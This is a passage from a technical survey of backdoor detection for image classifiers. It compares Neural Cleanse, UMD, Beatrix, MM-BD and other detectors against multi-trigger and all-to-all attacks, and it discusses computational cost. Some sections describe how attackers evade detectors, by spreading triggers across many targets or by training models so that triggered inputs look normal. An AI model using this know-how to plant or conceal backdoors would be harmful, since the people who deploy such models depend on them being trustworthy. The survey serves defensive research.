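When Wang, Tian and colleagues applied the original Neural Cleanse repair to models with five or more targets, the attacks still succeeded 68% to 74% of the time. The models and triggers differed, but a gap this large supports the view that the earlier repair failed because the search had recovered the wrong patterns. The results in the table cover only models in which UMD detected the attack; a defender would have no reason to repair the others.

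### The cost of testing every pair

UMD needs 90 recovered triggers for a model with ten classes and 1,806 for one with 43. It then compares every trigger with every other class pair, so the number of transfer values grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of classes, from 8,010 for ten classes to about 3.3 million for 43.

The defender needs fewer batches of predictions than there are transfers to measure, because adding a trigger to the images of one class and running the model on them gives the transfer to every possible target of that class. Ten classes require 900 batches and 43 classes about 78,000, with no further optimisation. The trigger searches take most of the time, and how long they take also depends on image size. Imagenette has ten classes, like CIFAR-10, but took 4.3 hours instead of 0.3 because its images have 49 times as many pixels.

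The method becomes impractical with far fewer classes than a large face-recognition model has. With 1,283 labels, the defender would need 2.7 trillion transfer values. Mirzaei and colleagues timed the method on models from five TrojAI rounds. It took more than 18,000 seconds per model in one round and more than 90,000 seconds, or 25 hours, in another. Their own detector took between 107 and 194 seconds in the same rounds. It measures how easily small changes make the model confident about images unlike those it was trained on, and doesn't recover triggers.

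*DISTIL* (2025), a newer trigger search, still runs through every combination of source and target class. It generates candidate triggers with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Yu and colleagues' detector avoids this search, but they found that an all-to-all attack leaves anomalies in the final-layer weights of every class. A detector of this kind therefore also needs something other than the model's remaining classes to compare each class against.

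## How the replacement tests fare against several triggers and informed attackers

Researchers usually evaluate the replacements for Neural Cleanse on models with a single trigger, but a dataset that several people have poisoned independently could contain many. In *Multi-Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2024) simulated this case by planting ten kinds of trigger in one CIFAR-10 model. The triggers included a single altered pixel, a checkerboard patch, a blended pattern, a slight warp and a pattern that a neural network computes separately for each image. They applied each trigger to a different 1% of the training images, poisoning 10% in total.

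They labelled the poisoned images in three ways. The attack success rates are averages over the ten triggers and four networks:

| Scheme | Label given to a triggered image | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared target | The same label for all ten triggers | 98.5% | 95.7% |
| Next class | The class after the image's own | 88.0% | 95.1% |
| Random target | A label drawn at random | 86.4% | 95.3% |

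The random scheme probably gave each trigger one randomly drawn target. If every image had received a fresh random label, the model would have had nothing to learn, and attack success would have been about 10%. Under this scheme, the checkerboard trigger reached 51.6% and an adversarially altered version of it reached 41.8%, both much lower than the other triggers. With a shared target, both had reached nearly 100%. If these two similar patterns were given different targets, the model would have split its predictions between those targets, which would explain why the two success rates add up to 93%.

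Planting ten triggers in one model barely changed attack success or accuracy. With ResNet-18, ten models with one trigger each averaged 98.0% attack success and 93.1% accuracy, while a single model with all ten triggers and a shared target had 98.0% and 92.9%. The next-class scheme needs more poisoned data, though. When Li and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the images in total, its attack success fell to 38%, compared with 83% for a shared target.

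### What four detectors made of the ten triggers

Li and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, MM-BD, UMD and RNP-U. RNP-U makes the model unlearn its ordinary classes and then looks for backdoor features. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen infected model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is calculated across all thresholds, so it doesn't show how often a defender with a fixed threshold would be right.

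All four detectors did well when the triggers shared a target. AUROC fell by nearly 50% with next-class targets and by about 40% with random ones. Because AUROC can't exceed 1, a fall of nearly half leaves a detector little better than chance. RNP-U did best throughout, but none of the four identified the infected labels with either next-class or random targets.

Neural Cleanse should detect an infected label more easily when ten triggers target it than when only one does. Nine of the ten labels are clean, and the search can use any of the ten triggers to reach the infected one.

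In a 2025 revision, Li and colleagues also plotted the trigger norms that Neural Cleanse recovered from ResNet-18 under the two harder schemes. The norms varied between classes with no consistent pattern. The researchers attribute Neural Cleanse's failure to every label being infected, which is true of the next-class scheme. With random targets, however, ten triggers would hit only six or seven different labels on average. The three or four clean labels should then have the largest norms, but the median would usually be the norm of an infected label, and the test would not flag the clean outliers.

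No such pattern appears, which suggests that the trigger search also had trouble. Several of the ten triggers warp or filter the image, or vary from image to image, and a mask with a fixed pattern can't reproduce them exactly.

### Why the two harder schemes strain UMD differently

In its basic form, UMD selects one group of class pairs whose triggers work on one another and compares it with the remaining pairs. When the targets are random, there are too many groups for this to work. If the ten triggers target seven labels, 63 of the 90 class pairs are infected. Removing one group of nine leaves 54 infected pairs among 81, so the median trigger size no longer represents clean pairs.

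The version of UMD that selects five groups would remove up to 45 pairs and still leave 18 infected ones among the other 45. UMD's good results with three triggers came from this version, but those triggers infected only 27 pairs, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform on a model with seven infected labels. Li and colleagues don't say which version they used, but by this arithmetic neither would have been adequate.

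The next-class scheme should suit UMD much better. All ten triggers send class 1 to class 2, class 2 to class 3 and so on, so they share the same ten class pairs. Whichever planted trigger the search recovers for one pair should also work on the other nine. The ten pairs therefore belong in one group, so the number of triggers doesn't explain the failure.

Weak backdoors might explain it, because UMD's search requires a success rate of 90%. The next-class triggers worked on an average of only 78% of images in ResNet-18 and 86% in MobileNet-V2, the two convolutional networks in the study. None reached 90% in ResNet-18. To reach 90%, the search would have to add something to the planted pattern, and what helps with one class pair may not help with another.

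Li and colleagues also don't say how many models they used for each AUROC. If they used ten infected and ten clean models, a detector that guessed at random would typically have an AUROC about 0.13 above or below 0.5, so small differences between the four detectors might be due to chance. The large drop from the shared-target scheme is harder to attribute to chance, because all four detectors showed it.

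Repairing the model without identifying the infected labels did not reliably stop the attacks. With 500 clean images, the lowest average attack success achieved by any of four repair methods was 10% for a shared target, 54% for next-class targets and 63% for random targets. The 2025 revision reports that unlearning followed by a second repair method brought attack success to 3% or less, with accuracy above 90%. Li and colleagues call these evaluations preliminary and don't say which labelling scheme they used.

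All of these detection and repair tests used triggers planted at the same time. When attackers poison a model one after another, later attacks can disable earlier triggers. In a separate experiment, the single-pixel trigger's success rate fell from 92% to 41% after training on the next trigger, and to 2% after the one after that. Such a model could have far fewer working triggers, and perhaps fewer infected labels, than the number of attacks would suggest.

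### Beatrix and a second index built on the MAD

A defender who can watch a model in use doesn't have to reconstruct triggers. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, look for images that produce unusual activity inside the network. Their method, Beatrix, works as follows:

1. The defender runs about 30 clean images of each class through the model and records the activations $v$ at one layer. The Gram matrix $G = vv^T$ measures how strongly each pair of channels is active together. Higher-order versions,

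$$G^p = \big(v^p (v^p)^T\big)^{1/p}$$

give more weight to strong activations.

2. For every entry of these matrices, the defender computes the median and MAD over the clean images of a class. A new image's deviation score grows with each entry that lies more than ten MADs from its median.
3. Images with unusually high scores count as suspicious. The defender can set this boundary so that 95% of clean images fall below it.
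4. For each label $t$, a statistical test compares the internal activity of suspicious and ordinary images that the model assigned to that label. The result, $R_t$, is large if the two groups have different distributions, as they should when some of the images carry a trigger.
5. The defender calculates an anomaly index for each label as in Neural Cleanse, using $R_t$ instead of the trigger norm. A label counts as infected if its index is at least $e^2$, or about 7.4.

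Beatrix uses the MAD twice, but only the second use depends on most labels being clean. The first, in step 2, is computed from clean images of one class, so backdoors in other labels don't distort it. Beatrix still worked when up to 5 of the 30 supposedly clean images per class carried triggers.

Beatrix did far better than Neural Cleanse on triggers that differ from image to image. Ma and colleagues trained 43 traffic-sign models, one for each possible target label. Beatrix identified 95% of the infected labels, and 87% of the labels it flagged were infected. Neural Cleanse found 8 of the 43 infected labels and wrongly flagged 78 clean ones.

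The final comparison fails when too many labels are infected. Ma and colleagues found that most infected labels had much larger values of $R_t$ than clean labels in models with one target, but that the index was no longer effective against an all-to-all attack. They warn that the index may fail when "more than a half of labels are infected", although the raw values still separated infected labels from clean ones when they tested eight triggers with different targets on CIFAR-10.

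The 2019 experiment with separate triggers had the same outcome, with trigger norms in place of $R_t$. In both cases, the defender had an informative number for each label but lost the information by comparing that number with the median and MAD of a model whose labels were mostly infected.

The parallel does not hold for all-to-all attacks. Neural Cleanse's raw norms are uninformative there because no small pattern sends every class to one label. Beatrix avoids this problem by examining images that already carry the attacker's trigger, but a buyer who inspects a model before using it has no such images.

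The index may also fail before half of the labels are infected. If clean values of $R_t$ were normally distributed, one infected label among many would need to lie about 7.4 clean standard deviations above the clean mean to be flagged. By the earlier large-sample calculation, this rises to about 10.5 with 20% of labels infected and 22 with 40%. Beatrix can detect infected labels at these rates only if triggered images differ very widely from ordinary ones.

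Ma and colleagues argue that infecting many labels makes a backdoor less stealthy and less effective. They cite earlier work in which infecting half of the labels in a 1,000-class ImageNet model lowered accuracy by 5% and attack success by 41%. Later attacks have weakened this argument. For example, the attack in *Universal Backdoor Attacks* infected all 1,000 classes with very little poisoned data.

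### Counting where images go

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, propose a detector that pushes each clean image away from its own class, without choosing a target class, and records which label the model then predicts. If the model has a backdoor, it should predict the attacker's target label unusually often. For each source class, the defender splits the other labels into two clusters by how often they were predicted and treats the frequently predicted ones as suspects, without ranking labels by trigger size.

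In a second stage, the defender tries to recover the trigger more precisely. The defender trains a reference model on a small set of clean images, then measures how strongly each part of an image affects the output of the suspect model and of the reference. The defender searches for the trigger where the suspect model is moderately more sensitive, because very large differences probably come from ordinary features of the class and very small ones from noise.

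The results with several triggers are good, but they cover only a few infected labels at a time:

| Model | Triggers | Accuracy over labels | Infected labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST | 4 | 87% | 86% |
| PubFig | 4 | 99% | 89% |

On the MNIST model with two triggers, Neural Cleanse was 90% accurate and found 89% of the infected labels. This agrees with the 2019 finding that it could handle up to three infected labels out of ten. Sun and colleagues don't compare the methods on four triggers, where the difference should be larger. The PubFig model combined coloured squares, checkerboards, sine waves and smiling faces as triggers, but only 5 of its 83 labels were targets. A detector that flagged nothing would have been correct for 94% of the labels, so the 89% is the more useful figure.

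The first stage is also fast because it doesn't run a separate search for each label. It took 0.5 seconds per image on PubFig, compared with 250 seconds for Neural Cleanse. The second stage took 541 seconds, but the defender needs to run it only on suspicious classes.

In principle, the counting step should suit all-to-all attacks, since each source class has one destination and the defender analyses each source separately, but Sun and colleagues didn't test this. DeBackdoor and the weight-based detector by Yu and colleagues have strong results on all-to-all attacks.

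Dividing destinations into two clusters always produces two clusters, even in a clean model. When Sun and colleagues applied their method to clean models, the recovered patterns sent 81% of MNIST images, 74% of traffic signs and 90% of PubFig faces to one label in each model. They treat these patterns as natural backdoors and repair them, but the detections would be false alarms to a buyer checking for tampering.

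### Attackers who train against the detector

So far, the attackers have made detection harder by choosing different triggers and targets. An attacker who controls training can also try to make the model look normal to a particular test. Ma and colleagues simulated this for Beatrix by training models so that triggered images would produce internal activity similar to that of ordinary images. The table shows three levels of effort, with the detection rate at a setting that wrongly rejects 1% of clean images:

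| Dataset | Effort to evade | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Triggered images detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Low | 92.7% | 98.1% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Medium | 89.8% | 94.6% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | High | 69.5% | 85.1% | 14.0% |
| GTSRB | Low | 98.5% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| GTSRB | Medium | 93.8% | 95.2% | 93.6% |
| GTSRB | High | 79.7% | 89.1% | 81.0% |

Evading Beatrix severely damages the model at the highest level, as Ma and colleagues emphasise, and a buyer would notice the poor accuracy. The medium level on CIFAR-10 is more worrying because almost half of the triggered images go undetected, while accuracy is only about three points lower than at the low level. The attacker gains much less on traffic signs. These figures are for individual images, so they don't show how often the defender would still identify the infected label.

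*MM-BD* looks for a class with an unusually large margin over the others, so an informed attacker has to keep the backdoor working without giving its target class such a margin. Wang, Xiang and colleagues conclude that this requires full control of training, full knowledge of the detector and a difficult, time-consuming optimisation. Someone who can only add poisoned images to a dataset is unlikely to meet these conditions. But a malicious supplier controls training, can read the published method, and needs to run the optimisation only once per model.

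Lowering every class's margin wouldn't be enough to evade detection, because the test compares classes with one another. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained five backdoored CIFAR-10 models with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example. The margins shrank considerably in all classes, but *MM-BD* still detected all five backdoors.

*MM-BD* also did well against three attacks designed to evade other detectors. It detected eight of ten models whose trigger changed with each image and all ten whose trigger warped the image. The third attack uses several triggers with the same target. Each trigger is deliberately unreliable alone, which makes it hard to find by searching for one small pattern, but together they work on most images. *MM-BD* detected all three models with this attack, each trained with a different amount of poisoned data.

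That attack uses several triggers but infects only one label, which is the case *MM-BD* assumes. An attacker who infects several labels may not need to optimise against the test, because the targets mask one another. That is probably why *MM-BD*'s AUROC fell along with the others' when Li and colleagues gave their ten triggers different targets.
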